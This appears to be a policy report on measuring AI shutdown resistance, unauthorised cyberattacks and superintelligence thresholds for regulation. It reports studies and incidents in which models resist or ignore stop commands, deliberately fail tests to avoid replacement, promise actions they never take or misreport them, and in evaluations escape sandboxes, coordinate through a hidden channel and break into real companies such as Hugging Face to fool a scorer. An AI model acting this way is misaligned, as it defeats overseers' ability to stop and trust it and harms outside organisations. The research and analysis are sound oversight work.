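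A stranger can switch off an agent that stops for anything resembling an order. Gemini 3.1 Pro readily obeyed genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones. Fable 5 stopped for only one hidden request, but it ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests when they had no signature. With only 32 attempts per model, the exact ranking shouldn't carry much weight. But a law that penalised only the failure to stop would push developers towards models that outsiders can easily halt.

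Models did not always shut down even after verifying that the request was genuine. In the SWE-chat sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request's signature. The models often gave mundane reasons. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another trial, it treated a warning about its computing budget, which included an order to stop, as a reason to work faster. In most failures on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the agent simply issued its next command.

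Biyani and colleagues blocked those commands, so their results don't show how far an agent would have gone. Their method also can't detect a model that talks its operator out of sending the request, so such a model would get a perfect score.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, reported a much less reassuring result in November. They tested 15 models, some of them newer, in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves the agent to carry out a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent must report faults in its own dose checks, and the report will lead to its deactivation. They counted any hesitation, stalling, misreporting or interference as self-preservation. They found it in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the step the person needed never happened.

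Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to stop 1.1% of the time in a study by Biyani and colleagues, but protected itself 64% of the time in one by Zhang and colleagues. The rates differ because Biyani and colleagues ordered the model to stop, while Zhang and colleagues mostly tested whether it would act against its own continuation without further prompting once it knew the consequences. Many of the scenarios in the second study didn't concern shutdown, and agents resisted most often (in 69% of episodes) when the decision was about giving up access or computing power. A law about shutdown commands is closer to what the first study tested.

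The second study also counts some behaviour that few people would want to ban. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, though many supervisors would consider it sensible.

Their most useful finding for an inspector is that the agents' words often didn't match their actions. In 35% of the episodes with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have done something it had not done. An inspector who read only the conversation would have passed many of these agents. Records of the agent's actions help, but they can also mislead, because an agent can file the required report and leave out the damaging part.

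### Palisade's experiments and the ambiguity objection

The argument over what shutdown resistance means goes back to experiments published in 2025 by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Thorstad (2026) describes the set-up in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Palisade asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

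The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When Palisade changed the user's message to tell the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when given an instruction that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

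A write-up published by BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, notes that resistance was also higher when Palisade put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In that condition o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 runs. The write-up reports its own replication, done by one person in one week, in which the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%). The replication was small, but it shows that the behaviour was not limited to Palisade's own computers.

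Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the main objection in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that Palisade had given the models two conflicting orders, to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which took priority. A model might therefore have blocked the shutdown to finish the maths rather than to preserve itself.

Researchers built an environment similar to Palisade's and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each condition. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as a failure unless Gemini immediately made the call that triggered the shutdown. Even looking around first counted as a failure. With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied 7% of the time. When warned that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, it did so 84% of the time. When the researchers added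 that this instruction took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied every time.

Two further checks supported their explanation. First, they told the model that its operators would wipe it and replace it with a newer one, which should provoke any survival instinct it had. Compliance stayed at 100%. They then went back to the unclarified instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, and it complied every time. The clarified wording also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. BlueDot's author found no resistance from o4-mini in 100 runs with similar wording.

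Palisade had meanwhile tested its own clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's. The two sides disagreed less about motive than readers had assumed. Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that they too attributed the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task. They also pointed out that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so one successful prompt doesn't show that the behaviour has gone.

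A reader who commented on the DeepMind post made what I think is the harder point to answer.

Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model that works this out to finish a maths quiz is already reasoning in the way that worries people, whether or not it cares about its own survival. Clear instructions can override that reasoning in a particular case, but nobody can write instructions for every case. One of the post's authors replied that a narrower version of this reasoning is enough to explain the results: a model given a task notices that being shut down would stop it from finishing. On this view, the experiment is little evidence of a general tendency.

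The difference between these positions matters less to a government than to researchers studying what models want, because an agent that disables its off switch to finish a spreadsheet is still running after someone told it to stop. Motive matters more when the government chooses a remedy. If ambiguous instructions are the cause, the operator can fix much of the problem with clearer instructions and a signed stop command, and an order to retrain or destroy the model would be excessive.

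Thorstad doubts that the experiments provide much evidence about catastrophic risk, because Palisade studied one task with no significant harm at stake, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4 once the models were instructed to comply. The objection about a single task was fair in June 2026, but it is weaker now that Biyani and colleagues have found failures to stop across 150 tasks and sessions. Their results also only partly fit the ambiguity explanation. Authentication greatly reduced failures in most models, as expected if confusion was the cause, but some agents continued after confirming that the order was real.

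Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on why models resist shutdown, because they varied who would be harmed by a decision while keeping the decision the same. Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. That difference is hard to explain by a wish to finish work. But a coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Models seem to resist both to preserve themselves and to prevent other losses, in proportions that vary with the model and the situation.

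Evidence on subtler resistance is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and rates them as weak but positive evidence for it. In one of them, harmful action was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the scenario may have produced the result. Neither study looked for slow, preventive steps such as gathering resources or hiding abilities.

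### What company policies say about shutdown

Companies mostly treat interference with shutdown as part of a wider worry about models escaping oversight. Stix and colleagues note that some developers have promised to assess abilities that could help a model "undermine human control", a phrase they take from Google DeepMind. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Its thresholds concern how well a model understands its own situation and how well it can evade oversight. A model reaches the first threshold when it is good enough at both that DeepMind cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control.

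This is a capability threshold, and it is sensible in outline because a model that cannot evade its monitors will probably get caught if it misbehaves. But it depends on the company's judgement of what it can "rule out", and it sets no numerical limit on how often a model may ignore or block a stop command.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a model that reaches "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. The 2025 version applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It lists undermining safeguards only as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it. A model could therefore block every stop command in a test without reaching "High". OpenAI's leaders might well hold it back anyway, but an outside official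 could not point to a published threshold that required them to.

### What a measurable threshold would need

A trigger based only on whether a model could block its own shutdown would apply to nearly every useful agent. In Palisade's experiment, the shutdown script was a file on the machine the model was using, so the model needed only the ability to read and change files to block it. Reading and changing files is most of what people pay coding agents to do, so removing that ability would remove most of the product's value.

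Whether a model can resist shutdown also depends on where the switch is. An agent that can block a script in its own folder may be unable to affect a system like Control Room, which withholds computing from outside. An official who wanted to measure capability would therefore have to specify the shutdown mechanism and the agent's access to it. A test of whether a model can defeat a switch that its operator has properly protected would be more informative, and it would largely measure hacking skill.

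A threshold based on how often a model resists shutdown, rather than whether it can, avoids flagging every agent that can edit a file, but the result depends on the test conditions. If a regulator acted against any model that failed to stop in more than 1% of trials, Biyani and colleagues' data show that the rule would flag one of the seven models on SWE-bench and four on Terminal-Bench when signatures were available. Without signatures, it would flag all seven on Terminal-Bench. A company's lawyers would ask for the test with signatures, and they may be right, because an agent should be suspicious of unsigned orders.

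Gemini 3.1 Pro would be among the four, with a rate of 1.1% over 3,000 trials, but the margin of error easily includes 1%. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether a company must show that its model is below the threshold or the government must show that it is above.

A model with a perfect test score may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls below 5% when *p* is above roughly 3/*n*, so *n* clean runs rule out failure rates above that level with 95% confidence. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's 1,000 clean runs therefore rule out rates above about 0.3%, and BlueDot's 100 only rates above about 3%. At 0.3%, a company that sent its agents a million stop commands a day could still expect 3,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take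 about 30,000 clean runs, which is feasible, given that Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 trials. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like the ones in the test, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

The instruction needs fixing too. The fairest version would give the agent a signed order and state plainly that the order takes priority over the task. This would rule out most innocent explanations for a failure, making it stronger evidence about the model. A regulator should also test unclear instructions, since real operators write them, but a poor result there would justify requiring signed stop commands more than withdrawing the model. The same test should include hidden requests to stop, so that a developer can't pass by building an agent that stops for anyone.

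Finally, a rule has to define resistance. The Kill Switch Act refers to sabotaging or interfering with a shutdown instruction, which fits what the models Palisade tested did to the script. That wording is a poorer fit for an agent that ignores a message and types its next command, the most common failure in the 2026 data. Ignoring a message is a reliability problem, and limiting how often it happens is a reasonable way to regulate it as long as the operator has a working outside switch. Disabling a protected switch after a verified order is much more serious, and a single confirmed case would justify an investigation whatever the average rate.

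## Testing for unauthorised cyberattacks

A penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its network, uses the same skills as a criminal. A test for unauthorised cyber operations therefore needs to measure both how well a model can attack computers and how reliably it attacks only those it has permission to attack.

For years, evaluators have measured how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They have only recently begun to measure whether models attack systems without authorisation, largely because models under test broke into the systems of real organisations in a series of incidents in 2026.

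### Measuring attack skill

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a computer with a security weakness, and the model proves it has broken in by producing the text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 of these exercises at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder. In results from April 2026 reported by Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on the hardest level, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished one exercise in under 11 minutes that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

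Each exercise covers a small part of what an intruder does. To test whether a model can combine the parts, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of AISI's ranges. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the gap between the two models could easily be luck. A score of 6 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%, and a score of 3 out of 10 is consistent with one between about 7% and 65%.

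These ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network. Finishing one shows that a model can plan and carry out a long intrusion. It is weaker evidence that the model could get into a bank's network or stay there unnoticed, though many small firms' networks are not much better protected than the ranges.

AISI's researchers also estimate how long each task would take an expert, then work out the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 they estimated this "time horizon" had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, their estimate had been 8 months. If officials set a capability threshold at eight-hour tasks when the best models could manage one-hour tasks, they would expect to have two years to prepare under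 the old estimate and 14 months under the new one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too, and AISI's researchers said the newest models were beginning to exceed what their tests could measure.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model at the time of testing, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI says that in July it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skill. If the gap stays at about half a year, a government that restricts a closed model because of its hacking skill will soon face a similar model running on computers that no shutdown order can reach.

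### OpenAI's critical threshold

No official threshold for attack skill was in force in September 2026, when OpenAI applied its own and declared GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High".

A model reaches the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and build working attacks on them, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A hardened system is one that its owners or makers have taken extra steps to protect.

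In August OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for that judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also broke through a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

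Whether this meets the definition is debatable, because one browser and one operating system are hardly "many" critical systems, and experts led the assessments. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside security firm Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

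OpenAI and Irregular may both be right, since "hardened" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI chose the cautious reading and delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which seems sensible when the evidence is mixed. A government that copied the definition into law would have more trouble, because a developer challenging an order would cite Irregular in court. The agency would then have to prove that its targets had been difficult and numerous enough. It could avoid much of that argument by naming the target systems in advance and updating the list as defences improve.

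Because Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI encrypted stored versions of the model, monitored all its use of tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also paused any internal work that did not comply with these conditions. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating, and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced security work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still has the ability to give such help, but refusals and access controls restrict its use. Under S. 5493, the pending Sanders–Casar bill, the finding that Astra has this ability could be grounds for a ban.

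### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were taking ExploitGym, a test of cyberattack skill with 898 exercises. OpenAI ran the test with its usual cyber safeguards off so that the scores would show the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

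Many of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service, and then a way onto the internet. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises, but they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent got its flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

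The agents had good reason to know that they lacked permission, and many said so in their reasoning. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized", noted that Hugging Face was unrelated to its task, and weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. METR estimated that about 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand. A few refused, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

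The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

OpenAI judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it went against the company's intentions, and called the incident a "warning shot". But its technical report also described an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Calling this combination rare seems too generous, because METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the required way, and developers work hard to make their models persistent. OpenAI's review also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure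 had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such probing.

The agents were clearly capable of cyberattacks, since they found previously unknown flaws and used them to take over parts of two companies' systems. The test set-up was also faulty. OpenAI had not switched on the monitoring it used elsewhere, which it believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff also had an earlier warning on 27 June, when they traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but they let the run continue.

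Better containment would have protected Hugging Face without reducing the agents' propensity to attack. The best evidence of that propensity is the agents' written reasoning, but there was far too much for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model had lied.

### Anthropic's four incidents

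OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and in September its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the firm that later assessed Astra. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic had turned off its cyber safeguards, as is normal for such tests.

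| Model | What it made of its surroundings | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Anthropic has studied this case less closely | Broke into outside systems | It attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised that the target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records | It never stopped because the target was real |
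| Mythos 5 | Insisted that the internet was simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | It was preparing another package when time ran out |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped when it realised the target was real |

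Anthropic first judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around a model. It seems unfair to blame a model for believing someone who tells it that everything it can reach is simulated. Ross McKerchar took a similar view of both companies' incidents in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, describing OpenAI's as more about containment than about an attacker.

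By September Anthropic had changed its mind, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and their recklessness in pursuing the task.

The evidence for this came mostly from experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the attack, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way about 1% of the time. So it could recognise a real system, but rarely did so once it had started attacking.

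The researchers then went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and reran it from there with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of them. If it had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common.

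But Mythos 5's beliefs about the target did have some effect. When the researchers added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route in every rerun, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic also warns that a model resuming a transcript full of bad behaviour may simply continue behaving badly. The experiments make it unlikely that a sincere mistake explains the whole attack, but they do not show that Mythos 5 lied about what it believed.

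Opus 4.7, by contrast, seems to have mistaken its target for a permitted one and attacked without checking. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often. This suggests carelessness about permission, and a clear list of permitted targets might have prevented the attack. The table probably makes the internal research model look better than it should, because the model continued attacking in most reruns.

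None of the first three break-ins took advanced skill. Anthropic said its models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, rather than complex flaws. A capability threshold set at OpenAI's Critical level would therefore not have helped prevent them. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, since OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. A government that waited for exceptional skill before checking whether a model stays within its permissions would have missed much of the trouble in 2026.

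### Incidents at AISI, Meta and Google

An incident in Britain helps to separate Mythos 5's behaviour from Anthropic's misconfigured test, because this time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. AISI was testing it in late July, again with some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical paper's figure of 19 instances of unapproved action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. In the most serious instance, Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise through a real open-source software project and contacted its maintainer. These attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

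AISI was unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Even so, the incident weakens the argument that poor containment was the whole problem. Mythos 5 had now targeted outsiders in two organisations' tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the internet access in AISI's test was deliberate. A human penetration tester with internet access would still be expected to leave outsiders alone.

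Meta and Google then confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. The incidents show that the models were skilled enough to get past the hacked companies' defences and that the tests were poorly contained. They are much weaker evidence of propensity, which depends on what the testers told each model and what it had reason to believe about its targets. Anthropic at first misjudged this in its own incidents, even though it had complete transcripts.

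An agency investigating any of these cases would therefore need the model's instructions, a full record of what it did, and permission to rerun it under altered conditions. The agency would also need a legal basis to act. If Congress passed the pending Kill Switch Act, companies could try to rely on its exclusion for structured testing, because all of these incidents began in tests.

### Measuring respect for permission

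Developers now run tests that tempt a model to exceed its permissions. Some tests use a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is a sealed-off computing environment. Others use honeypots, which are fake targets that a well-behaved model would leave alone. The sandbox results below come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Help Net Security reported in November 2026.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rates |
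|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Anthropic's replica of a misconfigured exercise | Taking a severely harmful action | Mythos 5: about 80%; Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| OpenAI's honeypots in the hardest ExploitGym exercises | Trying to get into surrounding systems | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

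The newer models did much better in each test, and the fall from 39% to about 3% in the sandbox test is large enough to take seriously. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to matter. But Mythos 5's rate was twice as high in the replica as in the sandbox, so the same model would pass or fail a legal limit of 50% depending on which test the agency chose. These rates also come from situations designed to tempt the model, so they are weak evidence of how often it would misbehave in ordinary work.

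The replica also raises a question of fairness, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after generating text that correctly described their surroundings as simulated. A developer could argue that a capture-the-flag exercise calls for attacking a simulation. But Mythos 5 had generated much the same text on the real internet, so an agency could not excuse a model simply because its output describes a simulation. It would help if testers listed the permitted systems and stated that the limits apply whether or not anything is real. A model that exceeded those limits would then have broken a rule it was given.

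Astra's perfect score should be treated with more caution. On 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unapproved supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI designed its honeypots with the Hugging Face incident in mind, and a developer recently embarrassed by one kind of failure will naturally work hardest to prevent it. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An official deciding whether to trust Astra should give more weight to AISI's result, since AISI did not build the model and tested for something OpenAI's honeypots could easily miss.

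Several of these cases involved impossible tasks. The agents went to Hugging Face because they could not complete their task legitimately, and two of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere when they could not reach the target in their exercise. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder reported that a model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems during an exercise that AISI had made unsolvable by misconfiguring it. A good test of whether a model stays within its permissions should therefore include tasks with no legitimate solution and give the model an acceptable way to report that it is stuck. Anthropic has added an exercise of this kind to its pre-release tests, and OpenAI is expanding its use of training that rewards models for stopping safely.

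The test should also be long. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic's researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when they gave the reminder three steps earlier. The original incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a short test that begins with a clear statement of the rules could make a model look much safer than it is.

Finally, a regulator would have to decide whether to test a model with its commercial safeguards on. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. A company seeking approval to sell a model could fairly ask for a test under those conditions. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all removed safeguards before their incidents, so a rule meant to prevent accidents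 during development would have to require tests without them.

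## Measuring how close a system is to superintelligence

Testers can count how often a model ignores a stop command, but nobody has a similar count for superintelligence. An official would have to start from a legal definition. Members of Congress have proposed two, neither of which is law, and a model could meet one but not the other.

### The two definitions in Congress

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill pending in the U.S. Senate, defines superintelligence more strictly. A system must meet all three of its conditions. It can operate autonomously for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks". And it may be able to change how it works in a way that might let it escape human control.

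The one-page summary from Sanders and Casar requires a system to meet only one of two criteria. The system must match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or be able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The looser definition, in the Sanders–Casar proposal, has much harsher consequences. Under S. 2938, a finding that superintelligence seemed likely would lead the Department of Energy to draw up options for Congress, which could include nationalisation. Under the Sanders–Casar proposal, a federal agency would supervise the system's destruction. The sponsors have a fair reason for setting a low threshold, since a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. But a low threshold will also cover useful systems that people still control.

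The wording of the bill's summary may already cover an existing system. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. That definition is very close to the summary's wording, so a prosecutor would surely quote Brockman. Rival models of similar ability would be in the same position.

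OpenAI's lawyers would answer that company presidents tend to praise a product at launch. They could add that Astra still fails at plenty of things a competent professional manages, but that may not help much, because a "broad range" of tasks doesn't mean every task. Their better argument is that neither definition specifies which humans to compare a model with. A model might match the average adult at law, medicine, translation and programming and still do worse than a specialist in each. The choice of comparison probably decides whether Astra qualifies.

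S. 2938 is harder to apply to Astra. The autonomy condition looks plausible, since OpenAI agents have worked for days without supervision, and "most domains" is arguable. The self-modification condition fits least well. Models now do some of the work of building their successors, but *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September account of its internal work, reported that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

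No one can safely run a direct test of whether an AI system could disempower humanity. An agency would have to measure separate abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and escaping oversight, and then argue that together they would be enough to do it. Two honest experts could completely disagree about that argument even if they had the same scores.

### Why AI research is the usual warning sign

Most proposals therefore rely on a precursor to superintelligence, most often the ability to do AI research. The worry is that AI systems could help build better ones, which would be better at building the next, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement.

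Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to develop, and each generation makes research one and a half times as fast. The next generation then takes four months and the one after that 2.7. However many generations follow, the total never exceeds 18 months (6 ÷ (1 − 2/3)), so something else, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow the process down. But suppose each generation also needs twice as much research as the last because the easy ideas have gone. With the same speed-up, the generations take six months, then eight, then 10.7, and progress slows even though AI is helping. The dispute over self-improvement is largely about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

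AI research also matters to regulators because it happens inside the company. A model can speed up work on its successor for months before any customer uses it, so a law that first applies at release would miss the most important period.

All three of the leading American developers have thresholds for this ability. The table gives the wording of their 2025 policies in shortened form.

| Company | Earlier threshold | Later threshold |
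|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | Causes "dramatic acceleration": two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| OpenAI | Is worth as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
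| Google DeepMind | Has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

These thresholds are far apart. If an agency found that AI had doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have reached its later threshold. OpenAI would be well short of its fivefold speed-up, though it might have passed its earlier threshold. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether doubling counts as "substantially" faster, and it surely does.

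Whether the pace of AI progress has doubled depends on the period used for comparison. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. The company put average growth from 2018 to 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. If a company chose a fast recent period as its baseline, the same progress would look like a much smaller acceleration.

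### What the companies have measured

The most direct measurement is to give agents research work and see how much of it they finish. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up to its September account, estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

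Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The tasks came from researchers' ordinary work, and researchers probably give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more. If that happened here, the agents improved more than the doubling suggests. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, but it would eventually stop resembling the work researchers do.

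In September OpenAI had declared that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim can be true even though such a system failed at more than half of the jobs lasting two to four hours, because an agent that only sometimes finishes a three-day task "can" do it. A legal threshold based on what a model can do would need to specify how often it must succeed and how much help it may have.

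Counting the work agents do is also a poor measure of how much faster the field is moving. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's figure that its agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind such numbers because research has many bottlenecks. If coding takes up 60% of a project and agents make it instantaneous, the remaining 40% still takes as long as before, so the project goes at most two and a half times as fast.

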